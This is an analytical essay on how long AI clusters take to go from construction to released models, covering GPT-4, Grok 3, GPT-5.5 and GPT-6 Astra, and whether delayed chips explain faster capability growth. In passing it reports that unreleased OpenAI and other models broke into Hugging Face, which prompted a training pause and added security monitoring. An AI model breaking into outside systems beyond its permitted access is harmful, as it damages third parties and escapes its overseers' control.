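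CoreWeave delivered the team's 768 GB200 chips on July 15, several weeks early. The team planned 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 spare days, which would have ended on November 12. Preparation took about 11 days longer than planned, because the team had to settle the design and the data, run smaller experiments and move its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's. The spare days covered the overrun. Pre-training finished 113 days after the chips arrived. Preparation took nearly a third of that time, which an estimate based only on the length of the training run would miss.

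Dial describes a choice much like the one in Sevilla and colleagues' theory. The chips and the deadline were fixed, so every week the team asked whether it would get a better model by starting immediately or by spending another week making the software faster.

A much larger model doesn't have to take longer to train, because a richer developer can use more chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. Marin's 11 weeks are therefore consistent with Nesov's assumption of three months for Mythos 5, but don't confirm it.

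### From a pre-trained model to a product

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, for which somebody has to write tasks and build a reliable way to score the model's attempts.

Post-training can take a small team months. In early September 2026, Hall wrote that Marin had built the tools to post-train Snowball, a smaller model, and would release it soon. Marin released it eight weeks later, on October 29. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes two obstacles that more chips would not have removed: open-source software for reinforcement learning is immature, and little good training data is public.

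OpenAI was faster with GPT-5.5. In late March 2026, Altman told staff that the company had finished pre-training a model code-named Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on April 23, about a month later.

Before then, nearly 200 partners had given OpenAI feedback on the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, and some Nvidia employees had tested it for several weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. A usable version must therefore have existed by early April. OpenAI had probably either finished pre-training well before Altman's memo or started post-training on an unfinished version, so the whole process probably took longer than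 a month.

A shortage of chips for serving customers can also delay the release of a finished model, as Nesov argued about GB200 racks. OpenAI closed Sora partly to free computing power for Spud. Spud's pre-training was already over, so the freed chips could help only with post-training or serving users.

Finally, developers now often give access in stages.

| Model | First outside access | Next step |
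|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | Selected partners, April 2026 | Withdrawn on government orders, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Nearly 200 testers before release | Paying ChatGPT users on April 23, 2026, API on April 24 |
| GPT-5.6 | Customers approved by the US government, under a plan reported in June 2026 | Wider release, which Altman hoped would follow about two weeks later |
| GPT-6 Astra | Business customers in a restricted program, September 3, 2026 | Other paying customers and the API over the following days |

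When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it withheld the API, the interface other companies use to build a model into their own software, because API use required different safeguards. The Next Web called this a meaningful delay for business customers. The delay lasted one day, according to an update in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

The government's role in the release of GPT-5.6 was new for OpenAI. The Trump administration asked the company to start with a small group of partners and planned to approve them one at a time, according to *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026). Altman told staff that this was the fastest way to a broad release. OpenAI again started with a restricted group for Astra, but it expected to reach other paying customers within days, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026).

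The OpenAI stages with known or expected lengths added between a day and a few weeks, much less time than it takes to build a data center. But governments can cause much longer delays. In June 2026 the administration cited national security and used an emergency export control order to make Anthropic take Mythos and a companion model offline. Selected partners had been using Mythos since April, so its release lag depends heavily on whether one measures to their first access or to the public's.

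### Several releases from one pre-trained model

A developer can post-train the same pre-trained model, or base model, repeatedly. The Next Web describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. In between, OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. If this is right, OpenAI built each of those five on an older base model or one it had only partly retrained.

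This also helps explain NVIDIA's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200 systems. Few of those systems were running when GPT-4.5 came out, so NVIDIA probably meant the later stages of training. If so, the model is good evidence that new chips can be used in a release quickly through post-training, but poor evidence of how long a new base model takes.

Further training can improve a model within weeks. Three weeks of extra training raised the coding and cyber defense scores of Large 4, a model from the French developer Mistral, before Mistral released its weights (the trained parameters) in October 2026, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

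When a developer repeatedly updates and releases a model, the release date is a poor guide to when the developer used most of the compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training, on average at the start of January, and releases a new version every three months from April. Each version adds 10 units of post-training to the previous one, a month before release. The developer used the first version's compute an average of 2.8 months before its release. For the fourth version, released the following January, the average is 10.1 months, because most of the compute still comes from the original pre-training.

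If each round of post-training takes 100 units instead of 10, the average age is 2 months for the first version and 6.8 months for the fourth. Release dates therefore become more informative as developers spend more of their compute on post-training, though a late version can still depend heavily on old work.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and some insiders think the companies should stop training new ones.

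These sources are anonymous and the article includes no test scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. But some of the unreleased models' capabilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

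If the fictional developer Larkfield had held back its finished model for another year, the release lag would have risen from 10 to 22 months and the total lag from 35 to 47. Its staff would still have had the model after 31 months. If Larkfield had never released the model, it would not appear on a chart of public models, but the cost of the cluster would still appear in the spending figures.

Staff can meanwhile use an unreleased model to develop its successor. Franzen reports that OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said at Astra's launch that it was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a major role in supervising training. OpenAI also tests models during pre-training, so it can see a jump in capability before post-training is complete. A company that stopped releasing models could therefore continue to improve them, although it would lose revenue that could pay for the next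 cluster.

Some safety delays also postpone a company's own access to a more capable model. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. A delay at that stage holds up the model for both staff and customers, even if the chips are ready. Anthropic also argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said only that its new safety requirements could slow releases, which might affect just the public release date.

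Some people see a compromise in which the companies keep their best models internal and give customers access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then benefit from a new model without a public release, and outsiders would have to use the products or published results like the Riemann proof to work out when it gained its capabilities.

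## Four clusters traced from construction to release

For a few clusters, enough dates are public to trace the project from construction to a released model without adding up typical durations for each step. The table covers the Microsoft cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, xAI's Colossus 1, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, and Stargate Abilene in Texas. Abilene has two columns because OpenAI says it trained two models there.

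| | GPT-4, Microsoft cluster | Grok 3, Colossus 1 | Claude models, New Carlisle | GPT-5.5, Abilene | GPT-6 Astra, Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | | | | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Construction start | | May 2024 | February 2024 | About June 2024 | About June 2024 |
| First operation | | September 2024 | June 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| H100-equivalents when training took place | About 8,000 | 100,000 or more | | 130,000 to 250,000 | About 250,000 |
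| End of training | August 2022 | | | By late March 2026 (pre-training) | |
| Public release | March 2023 | February 2025 | | April 2026 | September 2026 |

"First operation" means that at least 100,000 H100-equivalents were working. A cell is empty where the date is missing or too uncertain to use. The dates begin with construction rather than the decision to build, so every total lag calculated from them is a minimum.

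### GPT-4 and the Microsoft cluster

Little is public about when Microsoft built the cluster for GPT-4. It used Nvidia A100 chips, roughly 24,000 of them by Nesov's estimate. Each is about a third as fast as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to about 8,000 H100s.

The last stage, from the end of training to release, is better documented. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI then waited six months to launch it. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, so the wait was closer to seven months.

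OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that wait, using an older model. Brockman saw it as a way to test the systems that would later serve GPT-4 to the public. So many people signed up that even the login system became a bottleneck.

A rough calculation suggests that the cluster must have been working by around the beginning of June 2022. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, 24,000 A100s perform about 3 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run would have taken about 77 days and started around that time. At least nine months passed between a working cluster and the release, and the training run took less than three of them.

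### Colossus 1 and Grok 3

xAI had a much shorter wait at both ends. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company heard that Colossus would take 24 months to build, and built it in 122 days. Epoch AI has 25,000 H100-equivalents running there by August 11, 2024 and 100,000 by September 2. Counting back 122 days from September 2 gives a start around May 3.

xAI also says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Its own timeline puts the full cluster 276 days after groundbreaking, and 122 plus 92 is only 214. The other 62 days probably fell between the completion of the first half and the start of work on the second. The same page gives the size of the finished cluster as 200,000 chips in one place and 180,000 in another.

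Grok 3 came out in February 2025, nine months after construction started and five months after the first 100,000 chips were working. Alderson's minimum of six months from a working chip to the end of training was therefore too long for this model, unless the count starts in August, when 25,000 chips were running.

Colossus reached 200,000 chips in the same month that Grok 3 came out. Using the cluster's size on the release date would therefore double the count of chips available when training could first have begun. xAI may have used some of the added chips in the last weeks, but they could not have done most of the training.

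The biggest difference between xAI's quick build and Crusoe's at Abilene was that xAI moved into a disused appliance factory in Memphis, while Crusoe started with bare land. The small size of xAI's cluster doesn't explain its speed. Abilene's first building took 16 months and held about 127,000 H100-equivalents, not much more than the first half of Colossus.

xAI also avoided waiting for the grid by bringing in gas turbines, some of them without permits. Power was a serious worry for other companies at the time. *GPT 6* quotes a March 2024 post by Kyle Corbitt, a former Google engineer, who had spoken to a Microsoft engineer working on a cluster for OpenAI. The Microsoft engineer told him that putting more than 100,000 H100s in one state would bring down the power grid. This is secondhand and probably exaggerated, but Microsoft was reportedly trying to connect chips in different regions because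 of it. Six months later xAI had 100,000 H100s at one address.

xAI itself credits its decision to take over the project and remove whatever was unnecessary. That may be true, but the company was advertising its own speed. The 122 days also leave out the search for a site and the failed attempt to get the computing power from Oracle. Few other builders could copy the whole approach, because it needs an empty building of the right size, a large supply of chips that is ready to ship, and a source of power that doesn't depend on a new grid connection.

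### New Carlisle and the missing model

New Carlisle's construction dates are good, but its release lag is unknown. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the site's user, though neither Amazon nor Anthropic appears to have said which Claude models were trained there.

Claude Mythos 5 could plausibly have been trained in the first seven buildings, which held the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. Nesov assumed that its pre-training used the equivalent of about 200,000. If Anthropic did train it there, the release lag was about 10 months, from June 2025 to April 2026, when the first partners got access, and the total lag from land clearing was 26 months.

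Anthropic had other options, though. Epoch AI also lists it as the user of Amazon's Madison site, which had an estimated 210,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and Anthropic uses Google's chips as well. If it split the work between sites, no single construction history would give the right lag.

### Abilene from the announcement to the first racks

Abilene has the most complete history of the four clusters, but even its announcement is hard to date. OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, about seven months after crews started work at Abilene. News outlets had first reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer, also called Stargate. GPT-5.5 came 15 months after the official announcement, 23 months after land clearing, and 25 months after the first reports.

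The announcement also covered far more than one site, with OpenAI committing to secure 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. At the end of April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had already passed this target. A week earlier, Oracle had said that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene. Capacity that OpenAI counts as "secured" may still be years away from being used to train models.

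The first racks of GB200 chips arrived in June 2025. *GPT 6* quotes a statement from July 22 in which OpenAI said it had recently started early training and inference (running models for users or researchers). The statement came about two months before Epoch AI counted the first building as operational. OpenAI could therefore start testing its software and fixing hardware problems while technicians were still filling the hall.

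The site then grew in steps. Epoch AI estimates that it had 130,000 H100-equivalents in late September 2025 and 250,000 in late December. It stayed at that size until at least late March 2026. The estimates are 510,000 for late May and about a million for November.

GPT-5.2, which used some GB200 chips, came out on December 11, 2025, before the second building had opened. GPT-5.3-Codex, which used only GB200 chips, followed in February. If some of GPT-5.2's chips were at Abilene, racks delivered in June contributed to a public model within six months. But NVIDIA doesn't say where the chips were, and OpenAI might have used them only to run the finished model.

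### Which part of GPT-5.5 trained at Abilene

Six days after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had trained the model at Abilene. NVIDIA says the two companies brought the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips into operation, completed several large training runs on it, and produced GPT-5.5. NVIDIA doesn't name the site, but the number fits Abilene, where the first two buildings hold about 50,000 chips each.

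Neither company separates pre-training from the later stages. Some outside analysts think only the reinforcement learning happened at Abilene, and that OpenAI had pre-trained the model elsewhere, perhaps on Hopper chips. They doubt OpenAI had enough reliable GB200 racks before late 2025. Brockman gave this some support in his interview with Stratechery. The interviewer had heard that Nvidia's new hardware was hard to get running, which might have delayed very large models, but supposed it was working now. Brockman answered "Yes, yes", though he may have been agreeing only with the last part.

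Abilene had enough computing power for the pre-training. At 40% of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the 50,000 chips in the first building would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. By Nesov's figures, GPT-4.5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The first building could therefore have completed a larger run than GPT-4.5's between late September and late December 2025, if the chips were reliable enough.

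Sam Altman's remarks don't settle the matter either. On March 12, 2026, he said that OpenAI was training what he expected to be the world's best model "right now on the first site in Abilene." *GPT 6* guesses that he meant GPT-6. GPT-5.5 seems more likely, because OpenAI was then close to finishing it and released it six weeks later. OpenAI had a usable version by early April, so the model was probably already in reinforcement learning when Altman spoke. That timing fits the analysts' view, but it would also fit if OpenAI had pre-trained the model at Abilene over the winter.

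OpenAI's description of the next model, Astra, is also ambiguous. Franzen reports that OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called it the first model the company had pre-trained on more than 100,000 chips at Stargate. The statement leaves open whether GPT-5.5 was pre-trained there on fewer chips or somewhere else.

There is good evidence that OpenAI did GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning at Abilene, but it is unclear where it did the pre-training. If it did both there, the seven months between the first building's opening and GPT-5.5's release were enough to train a new base model and turn it into a product. If it did only the reinforcement learning there, part of the model came from an older cluster, and the model's real lag was longer than seven months.

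In April 2026 Brockman described GPT-5.5 as a new pre-trained model that drew on "maybe two years' worth of research". Some of that research would have begun around April 2024, before crews started to clear the land at Abilene.

### Astra's training and delayed release

There is much less doubt about where Astra was trained. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, reports that Clark said it was pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data center in Texas.

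OpenAI hasn't given dates for the run, but other events narrow them down. The site didn't have room for about 100,000 GB200 chips until late December 2025, so the run is very unlikely to have reached full size before then. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. Altman had also demonstrated the model to policymakers in Washington that week. Pre-training must have ended by late July, and probably earlier, since the model also needed reinforcement learning.

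*GPT 6* estimates that pre-training lasted from about January to July 2026, which fits within these limits. Six months on 100,000 chips would give about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the total for a three-month run. But those dates are the author's guesses, and part of the period may have been spent on preparation or interrupted runs.

Safety concerns then delayed Astra. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models. On August 18, many other Astra workloads were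 still on hold until engineers could move them into more secure environments.

Unlike holding back a finished model, this delay made chips that were ready to train Astra wait for better security, so both researchers and customers lost time. The new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. *GPT 6* dates the pause in reinforcement learning to August 14 through 28, but OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense on August 18, so the pause probably began earlier.

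A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly for extra safety work. *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026) also puts the delay at several weeks. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, initially to a limited group, 27 months after construction began at Abilene. Even a two-month delay would account for only about 7% of those 27 months.

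### How large Astra's cluster was

Astra's roughly 100,000 GB200 chips, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, come to about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gives the same figure for all of Abilene from December 2025 to at least late March 2026, so Astra's pre-training would have used the full capacity of the two buildings then in operation.

By the time Astra came out, the site was much larger. The September row below assumes that all six buildings Oracle had delivered by September 10 were running, with 127,000 H100-equivalents each.

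| Date | H100-equivalents at Abilene | Compared with Astra's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 250,000 | 1 times |
| Late May 2026 | 510,000 | 2 times |
| September 10, 2026 | 760,000 | 3 times |
| November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 4 times |

Using the site's size at Astra's release would therefore overstate the model's pre-training cluster by a factor of at least two, and perhaps three. The possible error is smaller for GPT-5.5, because Abilene still had only two working buildings when that model came out. The site's size at release would overstate its cluster by a factor of two at most, if OpenAI had trained it only in the first building.

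The mismatch for Astra doesn't depend on the exact speed of a GB200. NVIDIA reports that GB200 systems trained the largest model in an industry benchmark three times as fast as Hopper systems. Counting each GB200 as 3 H100s instead of 2.5 would raise the estimate for Astra's cluster to 300,000 H100-equivalents, but it would raise the figures for the site by the same proportion.

The definition of a chip matters more. If OpenAI counted the two processors in each package separately, Astra's cluster was half as large, and the site had four times the cluster's computing power by late May. This is unlikely, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the hardware NVLink72, and 72 is the number of packages.

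PC Gamer reports Huang's figure as 100,000 server racks, which can't be right. At 72 chips per rack, that would be 7.2 million chips, or 18 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold only slightly more than that in total by the end of 2025. Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later work. That equals a million H100-equivalents, the size Epoch AI gives for the completed Abilene site.

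The mismatch could be smaller than it appears, because OpenAI said "more than" 100,000 and pre-training might have spread into new buildings if it continued into the summer. OpenAI may also have used more of the site for reinforcement learning. But Cleanview found evidence that the third and fourth buildings were not yet online in June, so most of the pre-training probably had to fit into the first two.

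### Comparing the lags

Three of the models have enough dates to calculate a total lag. The lags in the table run from the start of construction and use the first operation dates given above.

| Model and site | Construction to first operation | First operation to release | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, Colossus 1 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| GPT-5.5, Abilene | 16 months | 7 months | 23 months |
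| GPT-6 Astra, Abilene | 16 months | 11 months | 27 months |

GPT-5.5 took 14 months longer than Grok 3, and longer construction accounts for 12 of those months. Astra's release lag looks long partly because its cluster wasn't complete when the first building opened. If we use late December 2025 instead, when the site reached 250,000 H100-equivalents, the lead time is 19 months and the release lag is about 8.

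By that count, the three release lags are 5, 7 and 8 months, and GPT-4's is at least 9. These lags vary much less than construction times. Sequoia's assumption of 18 to 24 months for construction and 6 to 12 for training gives a total of 24 to 36 months, which fits Astra but is slightly too long for GPT-5.5 and far too long for Grok 3.

Averaging the lags of these four sites would not give a typical figure for the industry. People know their dates because the sites were unusually large or quick to build, or because a well-known model came out of them. Abilene also supplies two of the three totals. Colossus 1 was fast even for xAI, whose Colossus 2 took about 8 months to start running, twice as long as Colossus 1.

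The table also leaves out slow projects because they haven't finished. A site begun in mid-2024 can have a total lag here only if its model came out by December 2026, about 30 months later. If Meta's Hyperion opens in January 2028 as forecast, any model trained there will have a total lag of more than three years.

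## How wrong dates distort comparisons of spending and capability

People disagree about whether correcting for the delay between spending and release changes the conclusion about whether capability growth has sped up. If late-arriving chips caused the speed-up, it should disappear when the spending is shifted later to account for the delay, but it should remain if something else caused it.

### The input behind a released model

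Suppose that models released at time t used inputs from t − L, where L is the lag in years. The input can be spending, new chips or installed computing power, provided that L counts from the same event. The input behind released models then grows at the rate

r(t − L) × (1 − L′)

Here r is the growth rate of the input in natural logarithms, so fourfold yearly growth is ln 4, or about 1.39. The growth rate is taken at t − L, the earlier date when the developer got the input. L′ is the change in the lag per year. If the lag grows by three months in a year, L′ is 0.25, and models released a year apart used inputs from dates only nine months apart.

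If growth is steady and the lag is constant, wrong dates distort estimates of capability per dollar but not growth rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth in the training compute of the most notable models at 4.1 times a year since 2010. If inputs grow fourfold a year and the lag is 18 months, this year's models used inputs one-eighth the size of this year's (4^1.5 = 8). Dividing their capability by this year's spending underestimates the return on each dollar by a factor of eight. That factor is the same every year, so the relative growth rates are still correct.

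A surge in spending is more misleading. In the table, the lag is one year and spending doubles every year except year 2, when it grows sixfold.

| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in the input behind that year's models | How capability appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold | Keeps pace with spending |
| 2 | 6-fold | 2-fold | Falls behind |
| 3 | 2-fold | 6-fold | Outruns spending |
| 4 | 2-fold | 2-fold | Keeps pace again |

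The same surge in spending could lead a critic to write in year 2 that spending had stopped working, and an enthusiast to write in year 3 that AI had started to improve without it.

A lengthening lag looks like a slowdown. If inputs grow fourfold a year and the lag rises from 12 to 18 months over two years, the inputs to models released at the start and end of that period are only 18 months apart. The later models' inputs are 8 times larger, which is 2.8-fold growth a year, while spending has grown 16-fold, or fourfold a year. Edelman and Ho's predicted slowdown is an example, with L′ equal to p/(1 + p).

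When the lag shortens, growth in inputs appears to accelerate. If inputs grow fourfold a year and the lag falls from 18 to 12 months over two years, the inputs behind new models grow 32-fold, or 5.7-fold a year. This faster growth can't last, because a lag can't fall below zero. Eliminating an 18-month lag entirely would multiply the inputs behind new models by an extra factor of eight, once, however quickly it happened.

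The lag can change a lot even when the pace of building stays the same. In the earlier example of four releases from one pre-trained model, the average age of the compute rose from 2.8 to 10.1 months over nine months, so L′ was about 0.8. If inputs overall grew fourfold a year, the inputs behind those releases would have grown only 1.3-fold a year until a new base model reset the lag.

The start of construction is a poor date for comparing companies that build at very different speeds. Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra are an extreme case. Astra came out 19 months after Grok 3, but crews began work on the two clusters only about a month apart, in the spring of 2024. If inputs are dated by the start of construction, 19 months of progress would seem to have needed almost no new input. Dating them by when the chips were working reveals a large increase, since Astra's cluster was about 2.5 times as large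 as the first half of Colossus, the cluster used for Grok 3.

### The chip surge of 2023

A surge like the one in the table happened in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) reports that quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold that year and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

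The next table shows how much new capacity supported each year's models under three possible lags, with 2022's new capacity set at 1.

| Models released in | No lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 (up 6-fold) | 1 (little growth) | No data |
| 2024 | 15 (up 2.5-fold) | 6 (up 6-fold) | 1 (little growth) |
| 2025 | 37.5 (up 2.5-fold) | 15 (up 2.5-fold) | 6 (up 6-fold) |
| 2026 | 94 (up 2.5-fold) | 37.5 (up 2.5-fold) | 15 (up 2.5-fold) |

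The "little growth" entries are based on Nvidia's sales, which Epoch AI estimates at 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 and 77,000 in the fourth.

If the true lag is one year, a same-year chart overstates the new capacity behind 2023 models by a factor of 6 and behind later models by a factor of 2.5. If the lag is two years, the chart overstates it by a factor of 15 for 2024 models and about 6 for 2025 and 2026 models. By 2026 all three columns grow at the same rate, so the assumed lag no longer affects comparisons of growth. The assumed lag matters most for 2024 and 2025, when the surge could have reached released models.

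The surge looks smaller in yearly totals. Epoch AI's sales estimates from January 2026 rise 5.9-fold between the fourth quarters of 2022 and 2023, but 4.6-fold between the two full years. Part of the 4.6-fold increase comes from better coverage, because the data include Google's chips only from late 2022. Nvidia's yearly total rose 4.1-fold. A chart with one point per year therefore shows a lower peak and moves some of the surge into 2024.

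### New chips and all chips

Since developers also train on older chips, the total stock of chips is usually a better input than the flow of new ones. Yearly additions of 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 give a stock of 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, which grows 7-fold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold. Growth in the flow drops from 6-fold to 2.5-fold from one year to the next, while growth in the stock slows over several years.

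The 7-fold figure assumes that no chips existed before 2022. If companies had already owned as many chips as they bought that year, the stock would have grown 4-fold, 2.9-fold and 2.6-fold in successive years. Epoch AI estimates that the actual stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022.

Measuring the stock of computing power instead of chip sales also builds in a delay. When sales grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, the average age of the computing power in the stock is 1/ln 2.5 years, or about 13 months. If capability follows chip sales by two years, it may therefore follow the stock by only about one. Applying the two-year lag to the stock would count the age of the chips twice.

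### Whether capability sped up, and when

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found similar rates but dated the change to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. For that analysis it fitted a single line with a bend, and for the later one it fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning.

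Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully. Its researchers fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. They fitted each curve to earlier data only, then checked how well it predicted scores over the next six months.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch index, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Across these three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

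The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind. WeirdML is also a weak test of a speed-up because only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

Scores may have started rising faster again in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached about 167 by then. The newsletter calls the result just one data point. Epoch AI had also changed its scoring method shortly before, but this moved strong models' scores by only about a point on average.

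### How much late chips could explain

The chip surge of 2023 lasted one year, so it does not easily explain the faster progress that began in 2024 and has lasted more than two years. It could account for the rate of progress in a single year. In logarithms, sixfold growth is 1.96 times as much as 2.5-fold growth, so if the index gains 8 points when new capacity grows 2.5-fold, it should gain 15.6 points in the year when the surge reaches released models. That is almost exactly the faster rate in Epoch AI's first analysis.

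By a rough calculation, the surge could explain only part of the faster trend. The new trend rises 8 points a year faster than the old one, which adds 16 extra points over the two years from September 2024. If the old rate of 6 points a year corresponds to 2.5-fold growth in new capacity, the surge would add 5.7 extra points in total, and only the part that reached released models after mid-September 2024 counts toward the 16.

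| Lag from chip sale to release | When the surge reaches models | Extra points after mid-September 2024 | Share of the 16 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2023 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 months | 2024 | 1.7 | 11% |
| 18 months | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 4.6 | 29% |
| 24 months | 2025 | 5.7 | 36% |

These shares depend on the dates and the measure chosen. If the change is dated to April 2024 and the lag is one year, the surge could explain about 40% of the extra progress in the next two years. If the calculation uses the stock of chips instead of the flow, with a two-year lag, the surge could explain between a quarter and a half, depending on how many chips existed before 2022. The calculation also assumes that points follow the logarithm of capacity, which nobody has established.

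The low end of the table is more believable. Adding one quarter for installation to release lags of 5 to 9 months gives 8 to 12 months from chip sale to release. The index didn't move as either a one-year or a two-year lag would predict. With a one-year lag, progress should have been fast from the start of 2024, but the best score rose by only about 4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of August 2024. Then o1-mini raised it by almost 7 points in one day. With a two-year lag, the largest gain should have come in 2025, but the best score rose by about 12 points that year, compared with about 16 in 2024 and 19 in 2026.

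If a surge in chip sales from early 2023 caused the index to speed up in September 2024, the lag was about 20 months, and progress should have slowed again around the late summer of 2025 as the surge's effect ended. But the record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Pairs of models from the same period are better evidence, because chips that arrived late should help both. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained model as V3 and released it less than a month later. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, a gap of more than a year's progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run than GPT-4, scored 137.6 in February 2025, below the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

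Re-dating can therefore explain perhaps a tenth of the speed-up since September 2024. It can explain more than a third only if the assumed lags fit the timing badly. It can't explain why the faster rate persisted or why reasoning models pulled ahead of other models released at the same time. Chips from 2023 could have contributed indirectly, through the experiments behind reasoning methods, but shifting the chart by a fixed amount wouldn't capture that.

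Reasoning models also use more computing power when they answer a question. The release lag for this computing power is close to zero, because a model that is already public can use a new chip as soon as the chip works. Peak speed may also be a poor measure of this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by peak speed grew 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, agent capacity grew 60% faster, so the choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of date.

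### The later speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, since late 2025, the company had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

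METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. But public scores show a similar change. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 24.3 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast, from then to Fable 5.2.

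The chip surge of 2023 can't be the cause, because the lag would have to be almost three years. A shortening lag is also unlikely. To make progress look 1.9 times as fast, L′ would have to be −0.9, which means Anthropic would have had to cut almost 11 months from its lag within a year. But the traced models took only five to nine months to go from a sufficiently large working cluster to release. The all-developer figure of 1.4 would require a cut of about five months, which is more conceivable but would leave almost nothing to cut the following year.

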